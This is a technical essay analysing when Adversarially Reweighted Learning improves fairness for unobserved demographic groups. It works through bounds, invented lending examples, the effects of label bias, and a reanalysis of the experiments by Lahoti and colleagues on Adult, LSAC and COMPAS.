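If *S* is independent of (*X*, *Y*), then *r* is 1 everywhere and the covariance is zero for every model. No model that uses only *x* can then have an expected gap between groups on the recorded labels, so ARL has nothing to correct. A gap can still appear in a sample by chance. If the true error rate is 10 percent for everyone, the measured rate in a group of 100 people will often be off by three percentage points. The covariance formula does not apply directly to AUC, which Lahoti and colleagues report, because AUC is an average over pairs of people. But two groups with the same distribution of features and labels still have the same expected AUC under any model that uses only *x*.

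When the dependence is weak, the possible gap is small as well, provided that the loss has an upper limit. For losses between 0 and *M*,

$$|L_s(h) - L(h)| \;\le\; M \cdot \mathrm{TV} \;=\; \frac{M}{2}\,E\,|r_s(X,Y) - 1|$$

Here TV is the total variation distance between the group's data and everyone's, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of feature-label pairs. In the lender example, it is ½ × (0.02 × 9 + 0.18 × 1) = 0.18. This equals the actual gap in error rates, so no model could give group B an error rate further above the average.

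The bound does not apply directly to cross-entropy because that loss has no upper limit. A model that is confidently wrong about a very small region can have a large gap in loss between groups whose data are nearly the same. Keeping predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 caps the loss at 4.6, which makes the bound usable.

Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive a bound for a developer who has a proxy for the group and knows how often it is wrong. They measure a model's bias on a group by taking prediction minus label for its members and zero for everyone else, and averaging over the whole population. The true bias is at most the bias measured on the proxy group plus

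$$\min\left(\mathrm{err},\ \sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}\cdot \mathrm{err}}\right)$$

where err is the proxy's error rate and MSE is the model's mean squared error. With an error rate of 5 percent and an MSE of 0.1, this extra term is 0.05. That sounds small, but if the group is 10 percent of the population, it allows predictions for its members to be off by 0.5 on average. Someone also needs data that include group membership to measure the proxy's error rate. Bharti and colleagues state that no method can guarantee this kind of fairness without true group data. In their reading, ARL skips the proxy and searches a very large set of subgroups, on the reasoning that any good proxy would be among them.

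### What the adversary has to be able to express

ARL's objective, divided by *n*, is the average loss plus the *f*-weighted average loss. If the adversary outputs *f*(*x*, *y*) = P(*S* = *s* | *x*, *y*), the second term becomes the loss of group *s*, by the same identity. The adversary looks for the *f* that makes the objective largest. With enough data for sample averages to match expectations, its best value therefore satisfies

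$$L(h) + \max_f \frac{E[f\,\ell]}{E[f]} \;\ge\; L(h) + L_s(h)$$

for every group whose membership probability the adversary can express. Any constant multiple of that probability will do as well, because only the ratios between outputs matter.

This guarantees that if even the best adversary cannot raise the *f*-weighted loss above 0.5, no group of this kind has a training loss above 0.5. But the guarantee can be very loose. When the flexible learner gives everyone with a score between 3 and 5 a 10 percent probability of repaying, group B's loss is 0.46, but the adversary can reach 2.30 by isolating the 20 people who repaid. Further training could lower the 2.30 without reducing group B's loss by as much. Wang and colleagues make the broader point that adversarial reweighting without demographic data cannot guarantee fairness for specific groups.

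A linear adversary with a sigmoid output can match the membership probability exactly only if the group's log-odds are linear in the features and label:

$$\log\frac{P(S=s \mid x,y)}{1-P(S=s \mid x,y)} = w\cdot x + v\,y + b$$

This holds, for example, when there are two groups, the features and label are all independent of one another within each group, and every category has its own column. Each column then contributes separately to the log-odds of group membership. US regulators have used a method that makes part of this assumption. According to Chen and colleagues, it estimates race from surname and address by treating the two as independent among people of the same race. The condition fails when features matter in combination, for instance if homeownership and marital status each reveal little about group membership but together reveal a lot.

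Linear log-odds are sufficient but not necessary. In the lender example, group B makes up everyone who repaid with a score between 3 and 5 but only 10 percent of those who repaid with a higher score, and no straight line can reproduce that sudden drop. A linear adversary can still isolate the 20 people who repaid with scores between 3 and 5 by upweighting low scores and the label "repaid", because nobody with a score below 3 repaid. These 20 are the group members with high losses, so the adversary does not need to upweight the other 80.

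### Four conditions behind one word

The amount of weight a group receives depends on how closely the adversary's output follows *r*. Adding up the weights of its members gives the group's share of the total weight:

$$P(S=s)\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f, r_s)}{2\,E[f]}\right)$$

The group gains weight only if this covariance is positive. ARL assumes that training the adversary to follow the loss will also make it follow *r*, and that the extra weight will then lower the group's loss. This requires that the data contain a signal of membership, that the adversary can represent it, that the highest losses lie where the group is concentrated, and that the learner can reduce them. Lahoti and colleagues do not separate these conditions. The invented examples below show how each can fail. In all of them, group B has 100 of 1,000 applicants.

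Suppose first that the data carry no signal about who belongs to group B, because the group has the same mix of features and labels as everyone else. The adversary may still find a region with high losses, and the learner may improve there. But group B makes up 10 percent of every region, including that one, so its share of the weight stays at 10 percent. This condition cannot fail by itself, because a group that is spread evenly is also not concentrated where the losses are high.

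The signal may also be present in a form the adversary cannot use. Let group B again be everyone aged 38 to 42. The model gives each of them a 50 percent probability, for a loss of 0.69, and everyone else has a loss of 0.20, whatever their label. Without age bands, a linear adversary can do no better than upweight everyone aged 38 or older, or everyone aged 42 or younger. Each of these sets has 550 people, including all 100 in group B, so the group's share of the total weight rises only from 10 to 14 percent. With a separate column for ages 38 to 42, it could rise to 55 percent.

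Even an adversary that can express the right region may not find it. Kearns and colleagues prove that searching for the subgroup a classifier treats worst is computationally hard in the worst case, even when the subgroups are defined by simple linear thresholds. They also argue that ordinary learning methods often solve such problems in practice, and they used linear regression for the search in their experiments.

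A group can be correlated with the features and have a higher loss than average, yet still lose weight if other applicants have higher losses. Suppose group B lives in a zip code where nobody else lives, so the adversary can identify it perfectly, and each member has a loss of 0.40. Another 100 applicants, all in group A, are self-employed. Given the recorded features, each is equally likely to repay or default, for a loss of 0.69. Everyone else has a loss of 0.20. Group B is the worst-off group, with an average loss of 0.40 against 0.25 for group A. But the adversary puts its weight on the self-employed applicants because their loss is the highest, and group B's share of the total weight falls from 10 to 5 percent. The learner cannot bring the self-employed applicants' loss below 0.69, so the adversary keeps its weight on them.

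The learner may also be unable to improve. Suppose group B still has its own zip code, but half its members repay and no recorded feature predicts which half. The model gives each of them a 50 percent probability of repaying. Their loss is 0.69, the highest in the data, and the adversary can raise their share of the weight to 55 percent, which halves everyone else's share. The extra weight doesn't help group B, because no model using these features has a lower expected loss on the group.

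A result by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou shows how strict the last condition is. A multiaccurate model is one whose predictions are unbiased, to within some tolerance α, on every group in a stated class. Unbiased predictions can still be inaccurate, as when everyone in the coin-toss group is given 50 percent. To prove that a group's error rate is low, they need a single function in the class that both picks out the group and predicts the labels inside it. If that function misses by τ on average and the group's share of the population is at least γ, the group's error rate is at most 2(α + τ)/γ. With α and τ both at 0.01, this bound is 8 percent for a group that makes up half of the population and 40 percent for one that makes up a tenth.

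Changing the representation of the data can change whether these conditions hold. When Kim, Ghorbani and Zou gave their auditor features from the second-to-last layer of the original classifier, the error rate for dark-skinned women after correction was 17.0 percent, compared with 12.5 percent using features from a network trained to reconstruct faces. They suggest that a network trained only to predict sex may keep less information about attributes such as skin color. The choice of features made little difference on their other set of photographs.

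A NeurIPS reviewer asked Lahoti and colleagues how anyone would know, in a given application, whether the identifiable groups include the ones they care about. The training run shows where the losses are high and where the adversary puts its weight, but users can't tell from this whether those groups are included, because computing *r* requires at least some data that record the groups.

### When the recorded labels hide the harm

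The analysis so far measures harm against the recorded label. If that label is biased against a group, a model can harm the group in ways that can't be detected from the features and labels.

The lender example shows this if the lender's records wrongly list members of group B with scores between 3 and 5 as having defaulted. As before, everyone in group B with a score above 3 would repay. But in the recorded data, both groups repay above 5 and default below it. The features and recorded labels have the same distribution in both groups, so *r* is 1 everywhere. A cut-off of 5 makes no recorded errors, so the adversary has nothing to upweight. The model still rejects 20 percent of group B who would have repaid. Knowing who belongs to group B would not help, because max-min training with known groups would also compute an error rate of zero.

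*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies this problem in criminal justice. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the data record who was arrested again. The paper cites evidence that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while police arrest Black Americans for drug offenses at more than twice the rate. A model that looks fair when predicting rearrest can therefore be unfair when used to predict reoffending.

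They tested how much this could matter for the COMPAS risk score, the commercial tool behind the dataset of the same name. For simplicity, they assumed that the records were correct for Black defendants and that some white defendants had reoffended without being caught. If these made up 12 percent of white defendants, the two groups would have the same true rate of reoffending. The gaps in the tool's error rates would then be larger than in the recorded data under most assumptions about how the tool had scored the uncaught reoffenders. The arrest data cannot show which of these assumptions is right.

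Lahoti and colleagues found that race was hard to predict from the features and labels in COMPAS, and that ARL brought no notable gain there. The NeurIPS reviewer called this surprising and concerning, since prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased. A weak signal of race limits how large the racial gap in recorded error rates can be, but not the gap in errors about actual reoffending.

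*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* recounts a finding by Obermeyer and colleagues about models that predicted patients' health care costs. The models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so comparing their losses would have shown no problem. But costs were used as a proxy for medical need, and *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) notes that the resulting algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

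Label bias can sometimes be detected. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn to outline objects in images from outlines drawn by people. When the outlines were systematically too tight or too loose for one group, the groups became easier to tell apart in the model's internal features. An ARL adversary might pick up such a signal. But the losses would still measure disagreement with the biased outlines, so the extra weight would push the learner to reproduce them more closely. Multicalibration has the same limit, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call unfair data the most important problem it does not address. In the health care case, the remedy was to change the label to an outcome closer to medical need, such as the number of active chronic conditions.

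## How the benefit changes as the correlation weakens

Even when the labels are accurate, a group usually overlaps only partly with the region that the adversary upweights. A short calculation shows how much such a group gains. Suppose that ERM leaves an average loss of 0.40 inside a high-loss region and 0.10 outside it, and that reweighting lowers the first to 0.30 and raises the second to 0.12. For simplicity, let everyone inside the region have the same loss, and likewise everyone outside it. If a share *q* of a group's members is inside, the group's average loss changes by

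$$-0.10\,q + 0.02\,(1-q) = 0.02 - 0.12\,q$$

This applies the earlier identity for a group's loss to the change in loss, with only two regions. The group's loss does not change when *q* is 1/6.

| Share of the group in the region | Loss before | Loss after | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.340 | 0.264 | −0.076 | The group gets about three quarters of the largest possible gain |
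| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.210 | −0.040 | The gain is still substantial |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.156 | −0.004 | Members outside the region lose almost as much in total as those inside gain |
| 1/6 | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0 | Gains and losses cancel |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 0.138 | +0.008 | Nine members pay for each one who benefits |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 | +0.020 | The group bears the full cost |

The gain shrinks much faster than the overlap. Going from 0.8 to 0.2 divides the overlap by 4 and the gain by 19.

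The break-even point also limits the size of the region. If the region holds a share *p* of the training data, reweighting changes the overall average loss by 0.02 − 0.12*p*. This change can't be negative if ERM found the lowest average loss, so *p* is at most 1/6. A group spread evenly over the data has *q* equal to *p*, so it can't gain. If the region holds 10 percent of the data, a group benefits only if it is more than about 1.67 times as common there as in the whole population. This argument applies only to training loss, and reweighting may still lower the loss for everyone on new data.

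The groups whose results get worse in the table started with the lowest losses. Under the simplification of equal losses, a weak overlap doesn't hurt the worst-off group, because the group with the largest *q* has the highest loss and also gains the most.

### Overlap and predictability

A group can be easy to predict from the data and still gain nothing from reweighting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are in the high-loss region. Group C consists of the 100 applicants in one occupation, none of whom are in that region. The recorded occupation identifies every member of group C, but reweighting raises the group's loss by 0.02.

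Group D also has 100 members, 30 of them in the region, and nothing else in the data distinguishes them. Members of D are a minority both inside the region (30 of 100) and outside it (70 of 900), so the best guess for each applicant is that they don't belong to D. That guess is right 90 percent of the time, which is the base rate. Ranking applicants by whether they are in the region predicts membership with an AUC of only 0.61, yet group D's loss still falls by 0.016.

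Group size does not appear in the formula, so a small group that is entirely inside the region gains as much per person as a large one. A scattered group gains much less. If its members are spread equally over five separate parts of the data and the region covers only one, *q* is 0.2 and the gain is 0.004. Being small makes this worse because the group has little influence on the learner's correction in the region. A group with 2 percent of the population can make up at most a fifth of a region that holds 10 percent, so the correction will mostly suit the rest of the region, although the formula assumes that every member gets the average gain.

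There may also be no real group with a large *q*. Wang and colleagues warn that a least advantaged group defined by performance may consist mainly of misclassified cases. Improving the model for those cases may then do little for communities that are actually disadvantaged.

### The cost outside the region

The break-even point depends on how much the correction raises the loss outside the region. If that loss rises by *c* instead of 0.02, a group breaks even at *q* = *c*/(0.10 + *c*).

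| Rise in loss outside the region | Break-even share | Change at *q* = 0.8 | Change at *q* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.080 | −0.020 |
| 0.01 | 9% | −0.078 | −0.012 |
| 0.02 | 17% | −0.076 | −0.004 |
| 0.05 | 33% | −0.070 | +0.020 |
| 0.10 | 50% | −0.060 | +0.060 |

Reweighting can raise error outside the region it upweights. This increase hardly affects a group that is mostly in the region, but it determines whether a group with little overlap gains or loses. A learner with enough capacity can keep the increase small.

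An average loss can also hide harm concentrated in one group. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a standard method that uses known group membership to set weights that make group and outcome statistically independent. In one condition, a minority with 20 percent of the population had a disease prevalence of 13.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the majority. The method gives each case in the minority a weight of about 0.79. Across 3,000 simulated datasets, the share of the minority's cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 extra missed cases per 10,000 members. This harm accounted for roughly three quarters of the apparent improvement in equality. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. Because Ionescu and colleagues drew the other features independently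 of group, their simulations show who can be harmed by reweighting but do not test the correlation assumption.

### When losses differ within the region

In real data, people in the same region have different losses and benefit differently from a correction, so the share *q* alone is not enough to predict how a group's loss will change. Suppose the average reduction of 0.10 in the region comes from a reduction of 0.22 for half of the people there and an increase of 0.02 for the other half. A group of 50 has 40 members in the region, so *q* is 0.8. The group's loss falls by 0.172 if all 40 are in the first half and rises by 0.02 if they are all in the second. The simple formula gives a reduction of 0.076 in both cases.

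The worst-off group can now lose as well as better-off groups, because it can lie outside the region, like the zip-code group that lost weight to the self-employed applicants.

Two groups in the same region may need opposite corrections. Suppose a region of 100 people contains 60 members of group E, for whom a long credit history predicts repayment, and 40 members of group F, for whom it predicts default. If the learner relies more on credit history, the average loss falls by 0.10 in group E and rises by 0.10 in group F. The loss also rises by 0.003 for each of the 900 people outside the region.

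ERM does not make this change, because it would remove a total loss of 6.0 from group E but add 4.0 to group F and 2.7 outside the region. If an adversary gives everyone in the region a weight of 11, the learner does make the change, because the net reduction of 2.0 inside the region then counts as 22, which outweighs the 2.7 added outside. Group F ends up worse off even though all its members are in the upweighted region. The learner favors the group whose total loss can be reduced more. If the losses of group F's members were twice as sensitive to credit history, the opposite change would remove 8.0 from group F and add 6.0 to group E, and the learner would make that change even though group F is smaller.

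A linear adversary cannot resolve this conflict, because the product of credit history and label is not one of its inputs. An adversary with that input might shift weight back and forth between the two groups, as in the lender example.

Related methods show this kind of conflict on UrbanCars, a set of car images in which the background and a second object are both misleading clues to the type of car. JTT trains a first model briefly and then upweights the examples that model got wrong. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reports that when the first model was trained for one epoch, JTT lost 8.1 points of accuracy when the background was misleading and 13.3 when the object was. Training the first model for two epochs reduced the object loss to 5.3 points but increased the background loss to 23.3. EIIL, which infers groups from a first model's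 errors, showed the same kind of trade-off.

*When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) explains why simple tests can miss such failures. The groups that EIIL inferred met the paper's two criteria for useful groups on some synthetic data with a single two-valued misleading feature, but they could violate those criteria on real data and when the misleading feature had several values or components.

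### Experiments that vary the link between groups and features

No published study of ARL appears to vary the correlation between groups and features directly. Lahoti and colleagues changed the share of women in the Adult training data, the share of wrong labels and the base rate among women. Changing the base rate alters the correlation between sex and the label, but for that experiment they report the training weights and not the women's AUC. They also gave the adversary the true groups as an extra input, so it could identify group membership perfectly. On Adult, the worst group's AUC was 0.881 with or without this input.

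Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) ran the closest controlled test in *Proxy Fairness*, using a different method. Their classifier decides whether to show a user a result from one of 500 providers. They wanted the share of each provider's results that the classifier shows to match the share with positive labels, and called the average mismatch the coverage error. In place of the providers' identities, they used groups based on how many training examples each provider had, and adjusted the classifier's scores for each group. The more groups they used, the more closely the groups matched the individual providers.

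| Groups used for the adjustment | Coverage error on test data | Share of the possible reduction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.11 | 0% | 66.78% |
| 2 size groups | 15.90 | 2% | 66.58% |
| 50 size groups | 14.96 | 12% | 66.03% |
| 100 size groups | 13.94 | 22% | 65.90% |
| The actual providers | 6.31 | 100% | 65.33% |

The "possible reduction" is what Gupta and colleagues achieved with the actual providers. The benefit grew steadily as the proxy improved, but even using 100 groups achieved less than a quarter of that reduction and already lost more than half of the accuracy. Finer groups also give the classifier more numbers to adjust, but that alone does not explain the improvement, since adjusting scores for each provider to maximize accuracy raised the coverage error to 18.75.

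Gupta and colleagues' results on Adult fit the distinction between overlap and predictability. Adjusting scores by sex reduced the coverage error across races from 3.73 to 2.23, almost as much as adjusting by race (2.14). Sex predicts race poorly, but the two sets of groups evidently needed similar corrections. The same proxies barely helped when they instead measured whether qualified people in each group were equally likely to get a positive prediction. They conclude that proxies work when they lead to model parameters similar to those the true groups would produce, and they show that poor proxies can reduce both fairness and accuracy.

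Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, prove a related bound for a method that learns a grouping of the data and trains a separate classifier for each group. Their objective measures how much better each group does with its own classifier than with the others or with a shared one. Under some technical assumptions, learned groups fall short of the true ones on this objective by at most

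$$3\,\max_k\ \mathrm{disc}(P_k, P_k^*)$$

where *Pₖ* is the data distribution in the learned group *k* and *Pₖ** is the distribution in the corresponding true group. To compute the discrepancy, take any two classifiers from the allowed class and compare how often they disagree on the learned group with how often they disagree on the true one. The discrepancy is the largest such difference. A learned group can therefore contain many of the wrong people at no cost if classifiers behave the same way on it. The bound limits the damage from a poor match but does not say how much damage actually occurs. Cai and colleagues' synthetic data use one fixed relationship between attributes and features, so they do not test that either.

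Comparing real datasets gives only indirect evidence, because they differ in many ways besides how strongly their groups are correlated with the features. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted ARL to predict continuous outcomes. Compared with an ordinary network that also lacked the sensitive attributes, ARL reduced the worst group's squared error by 8 percent on data about crime in US communities and by 0.2 percent on law school data, and made no difference on census data. An ordinary network that received the sensitive attributes as inputs had a lower worst-group error than ARL on all three datasets.

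A proper test would have to vary the correlation while holding the task's difficulty fixed. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) illustrates why with Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is correlated with the type of bird. Replacing the background with noise removes the misleading clue, and replacing the bird with noise forces the model to rely on it, but the statistical association between the bird and background labels is the same in both cases. Similarly, adding noise to the features in Cai and colleagues' synthetic data would weaken the features' link to the sensitive attributes but also make the label harder to predict.

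### Luo and colleagues' objection

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients*, object to methods that cluster people by their features and treat the clusters as groups. They argue that a large overlap between the clusters and the real groups is hard to guarantee, especially when many of the groups are unknown. The calculation above supports their concern, since an overlap of 0.2 leaves almost no benefit. Their objection to ARL is instead that it gives too much weight to mislabeled outliers. Their own method also assumes that features are correlated with sensitive attributes.

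Their alternative adds information from training. For each person, they compute the size of the gradient in the network's last layer, which for each class is

$$g = z(x)\cdot|\hat{y} - y|$$

where *z*(*x*) is the network's internal representation of the person and |*ŷ* − *y*| is its prediction error. They connect each person to those with the most similar gradients, and the adversary computes a person's weight from the whole neighborhood. An isolated outlier then has less chance of getting a very large weight.

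Luo and colleagues plausibly argue that features combined with the model's error reveal more about group membership than features alone, but ARL's adversary already has the label as well as the features. Once the learner's parameters are fixed, the gradient is a function of *x* and *y*, so it can't contain any information about the group that *x* and *y* lack. It can only make that information easier for a simple adversary to use. Even this advantage isn't guaranteed. In the linear case they analyze, their formula gives zero correlation between the group and the product of feature and error when the two noise terms have the same mean.

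The experiments measure the worst group's AUC on COMPAS and BNP (insurance claims) and its top-20 accuracy on MIMIC-III (hospital records). All values are percentages.

| Dataset | ERM | ARL | Full method | Without gradients | Without the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 41.05 | 44.32 | 44.85 | 44.36 | 44.38 |
| BNP | 48.25 | 48.92 | 50.27 | 49.98 | 49.33 |
| MIMIC-III | 19.32 | 19.57 | 20.46 | 20.31 | 19.98 |

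The full method does best on all three datasets, but removing the gradients reduces performance by only 0.15 to 0.49 points. On BNP and MIMIC-III, removing the graph reduces it about three times as much as removing the gradients does. On those two datasets, most of the advantage over ARL therefore seems to come from sharing weights among neighbors.

These results are also weak evidence about unobserved groups for other reasons. Nearly all the COMPAS and BNP AUCs are below 50 percent, which is worse than random ranking. Luo and colleagues also decided when to stop training based on the worst group's validation performance, which requires group labels. For BNP, they used a chi-squared test to select four anonymous columns as the protected attributes. Such a test tends to select columns that are related to the rest of the data, which favors any method that relies on such a relationship.

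Gradients also reveal more about groups in some datasets than in others. *Grad2Fair* (2026), which applies the idea to graph data, found that the difference in average gradients between demographic groups varies significantly across datasets.

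## What the experiments found and where the gains came from

The experiments Lahoti and colleagues published in 2020 are still the most detailed evidence on how ARL affects groups whose membership is unobserved. They used 40,701 records from Adult, 27,479 from LSAC and 7,215 from COMPAS. Race (White or Black) and sex (male or female) define four groups. Each result is the average of ten runs with different random initial parameters.

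### ARL against ordinary training

| Dataset | AUC measured on | ERM | ARL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Everyone | 0.898 | 0.907 | +0.9 |
| Adult | Worst-off group | 0.867 | 0.881 | +1.4 |
| Adult | Smallest group | 0.875 | 0.942 | +6.7 |
| LSAC | Everyone | 0.813 | 0.823 | +1.0 |
| LSAC | Worst-off group | 0.790 | 0.798 | +0.8 |
| LSAC | Smallest group | 0.824 | 0.832 | +0.8 |
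| COMPAS | Everyone | 0.748 | 0.743 | −0.5 |
| COMPAS | Worst-off group | 0.674 | 0.658 | −1.6 |
| COMPAS | Smallest group | 0.774 | 0.785 | +1.1 |

Black women, the smallest group in Adult, gained a great deal. Every other number in the table changed by less than two points, and results for the worst-off group in COMPAS got worse.

Lahoti and colleagues describe these results a little more favorably than their numbers warrant. They report gains for the worst-off group of 2 points on Adult and 1 point on LSAC, but the gains in their table are 1.4 and 0.8. They report no notable difference from ERM on COMPAS, but the worst-off group's loss there was slightly larger than the 1.4-point gain on Adult. They attribute the COMPAS result to noisy labels and to groups that are hard to identify. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer asked them for a clearer explanation.

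### Who gained on Adult

| Group in Adult | ERM | ARL | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.879 | 0.881 | +0.2 |
| White women | 0.881 | 0.927 | +4.6 |
| Black men | 0.914 | 0.917 | +0.3 |
| Black women | 0.875 | 0.942 | +6.7 |

Under ERM, men and women as a whole both had an AUC of 0.882. ARL raised the AUC to 0.930 for women and 0.885 for men, so nearly all of the gain went to women and a gap opened between the two groups. Max-min fairness permits this gap because women improved without any group doing worse.

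The AUC of the worst-off group rose by 1.4 points under ARL, even though white men, the worst-off group under ARL, gained only 0.2 points. The ERM value for the worst-off group, 0.867, is lower than the average AUC of any group in the table, which makes sense only if Lahoti and colleagues took the lowest AUC in each run and then averaged over the runs. Under ERM, Black women's AUC varied a lot from run to run, with a standard deviation of 0.024, while white men's hardly changed. White men were the worst-off group, at about 0.879, when Black women's AUC was high, but in bad runs Black women's AUC fell well below that. If Black women's AUC follows a normal distribution with the reported mean and standard deviation, the expected minimum of the two groups' AUCs is 0.867, exactly the published figure.

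So most of the 1.4-point gain comes from getting rid of the bad runs for Black women. That is a real benefit, because a developer usually deploys one trained model and can't tell a good run from a bad one without group labels.

The gain for Black women is also large compared with the spread across runs, which was 0.013 under ARL. But this spread reflects only the models' random starting points, not the uncertainty from having few high-income Black women in the test data. For a hypothetical test set with 30 positive and 600 negative members of a group, the sampling error of an AUC of 0.90 is about 0.04 by a standard formula. Comparing two models on the same people cancels some but not all of this error.

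Lahoti and colleagues' paper describes AUC as robust to class imbalance. One of its NeurIPS reviewers thought this too strong, because precision and recall are more informative when one label is very rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 people in a group are positive. Even with an AUC of 0.94, a model might find 41 of them but also flag 95 of the other 950, so that 7 in 10 of the people it flags are false positives.

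### Methods that know the groups

Lahoti and colleagues also compared ARL with two methods that use the sensitive attributes in training. Inverse probability weighting (IPW) gives each person a fixed weight of one divided by their group's share of the data, so that every group has the same total weight. A second version divides by the share of the data that has both the person's group and their label. MinDiff, a method from some of the same researchers, adds a penalty for differences between groups to the training loss, with one term for sex and one for race. It aims for parity, so that people who merit a positive decision are equally likely to get one in every group.

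Each cell below gives the AUC of the worst-off group, then that of the smallest.

| Dataset | ARL | IPW by group | IPW by group and label | MinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.881 / 0.942 | 0.876 / 0.883 | 0.877 / 0.932 | 0.835 / 0.863 |
| LSAC | 0.798 / 0.832 | 0.772 / 0.775 | 0.784 / 0.785 | 0.805 / 0.840 |
| COMPAS | 0.658 / 0.785 | 0.679 / 0.759 | 0.678 / 0.764 | 0.645 / 0.748 |

ARL does best on both measures on Adult, without using the sensitive attributes. On COMPAS, its AUC for the worst-off group is about 2 points below that of either version of IPW, so the paper overstates the result when it says ARL is comparable or better on all datasets. On LSAC, MinDiff beats ARL for both groups and has a slightly higher overall AUC (0.826 against 0.823). Lahoti and colleagues call this comparable performance and conclude that MinDiff narrows gaps without helping the worst-off. That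 conclusion fits Adult and COMPAS, where MinDiff lowers overall AUC by 5 and 2 points. On LSAC, however, it raises the worst-off group's AUC by 1.5 points over ERM, nearly twice ARL's gain.

The comparison puts the methods that use group labels at a slight disadvantage, because Lahoti and colleagues tuned them by overall AUC too. Someone with the group labels that IPW needs could also use them to pick the settings that work best for the worst-off group.

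On LSAC, IPW with group-based weights lowered the smallest group's AUC to 0.775, from 0.824 under ERM, even though it gave that group more weight. A fixed weight can be very large for a rare group, and the learner may then overfit the group's few examples. ARL keeps half of its weight uniform, which would limit this overfitting.

### Taking inputs away from the adversary

The strongest clues about why ARL works come from runs in which Lahoti and colleagues changed the adversary's inputs. The next table compares those runs with IPW, which uses fixed weights. All results are for the Adult dataset. The last column shows how much of ARL's 6.7-point gain for Black women each version achieved.

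| What the weights depend on | Everyone | Worst-off group | Black women | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0% |
| Attributes, learned | 0.900 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 6% |
| Attributes, fixed (IPW) | 0.897 | 0.876 | 0.883 | 12% |
| Attributes and label, learned | 0.907 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 48% |
| Attributes and label, fixed (IPW) | 0.897 | 0.877 | 0.932 | 85% |
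| Features, attributes and label, learned | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.932 | 85% |
| Features and label, learned (standard ARL) | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 | 100% |

An adversary given only race and sex can upweight Black women as a group, but it achieved almost none of the gain. Letting the weights also depend on the label produced about half of the gain with learned weights and 85 percent with fixed weights. Overall AUC and the worst-off group's AUC both reached their full ARL levels once the learned weights used the label.

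The benefit of the features is less certain. Giving the adversary features and label instead of attributes and label raised Black women's AUC by another 3.5 points. Lahoti and colleagues explain that features let the adversary pick out the people within a group who need more weight. But fixed weights by group and label, which don't use features, came within a point of standard ARL. An adversary given features, label and attributes also did a point worse than one given only features and label, even though it could have ignored the attributes. ARL's results had a spread of 1.3 points across runs, so differences of this size on Adult are hard to interpret.

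### Class imbalance as the rival explanation

ARL may have achieved these results mainly by giving more weight to positive examples, rather than by discovering groups. Only 23 percent of the people in Adult are positive, meaning that they earn more than $50,000. A model trained on such data can reach a low average loss while learning relatively little about the positives, and giving them more weight is an old remedy for this problem.

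The learned weights support this. Positives had weights near 4, against an average of 2, so they held about 0.23 × 4/2, or 46 percent, of the total weight, compared with 23 percent under ERM and 50 percent under ordinary class balancing. The adversary therefore came very close to balancing the classes, which Lahoti and colleagues describe as an interesting side effect.

A linear adversary could hardly have avoided giving high weights to positives that the learner already classifies correctly. The negatives that the learner misclassifies look like high earners, for instance because of their education or occupation. Upweighting them by those features also upweights the positives who look most like high earners, whom the learner already gets right. The misclassified positives look like low earners, so they can get a high weight only through a large coefficient on the label, which raises the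 weight of every positive.

Class balancing would also help some groups more than others. Women in the Adult census data are much less likely than men to have high incomes, so high-income women are the rarest examples, and very few of them are Black. This matches the pattern of gains on Adult, where men gained almost nothing. An adversary that identified women without using the label could have produced this pattern only by upweighting all women, and the run with attributes alone shows that this achieves little.

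Rebalancing the labels cannot account for the gains on LSAC, even though its classes are also imbalanced. An adversary given only the sensitive attributes did as well as standard ARL for the worst-off group (0.799 against 0.798) and better for the smallest group (0.846 against 0.832). Adding the label changed neither result by more than 0.002. The other features cannot account for the gains either, since this adversary was not given them. The gains are small, however. The score for white women, the worst-off group, rose from 0.790 to 0.799, with standard deviations of 0.003 and 0.007 across runs.

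On COMPAS, giving the adversary the features seems to have lowered the AUC of the worst-off group. That group's AUC was 0.658 when the adversary was given features and label, compared with 0.681 when it was given sensitive attributes and label, and 0.674 under ERM.

### Can class weights change a ranking at all?

There is a theoretical objection to the class-imbalance explanation. Suppose that positives have weight *a* and negatives weight *b*, and that a person with features *x* has a true probability *p* of being positive. The prediction with the lowest weighted cross-entropy is then

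$$p' = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

With weights of 4 and 1, a true probability of 10 percent becomes a prediction of 31 percent, and 20 percent becomes 50. The weights multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, *a*/*b*, so the ranking doesn't change and every group's AUC stays the same.

That holds for a learner that can represent any function and has unlimited data. Lahoti and colleagues' network is small and was trained on about 28,000 people from Adult. Class weights affect which errors such a network reduces most, so they can change its ranking. Class balancing could therefore have raised the AUC, but only because ERM's AUC was below the best achievable.

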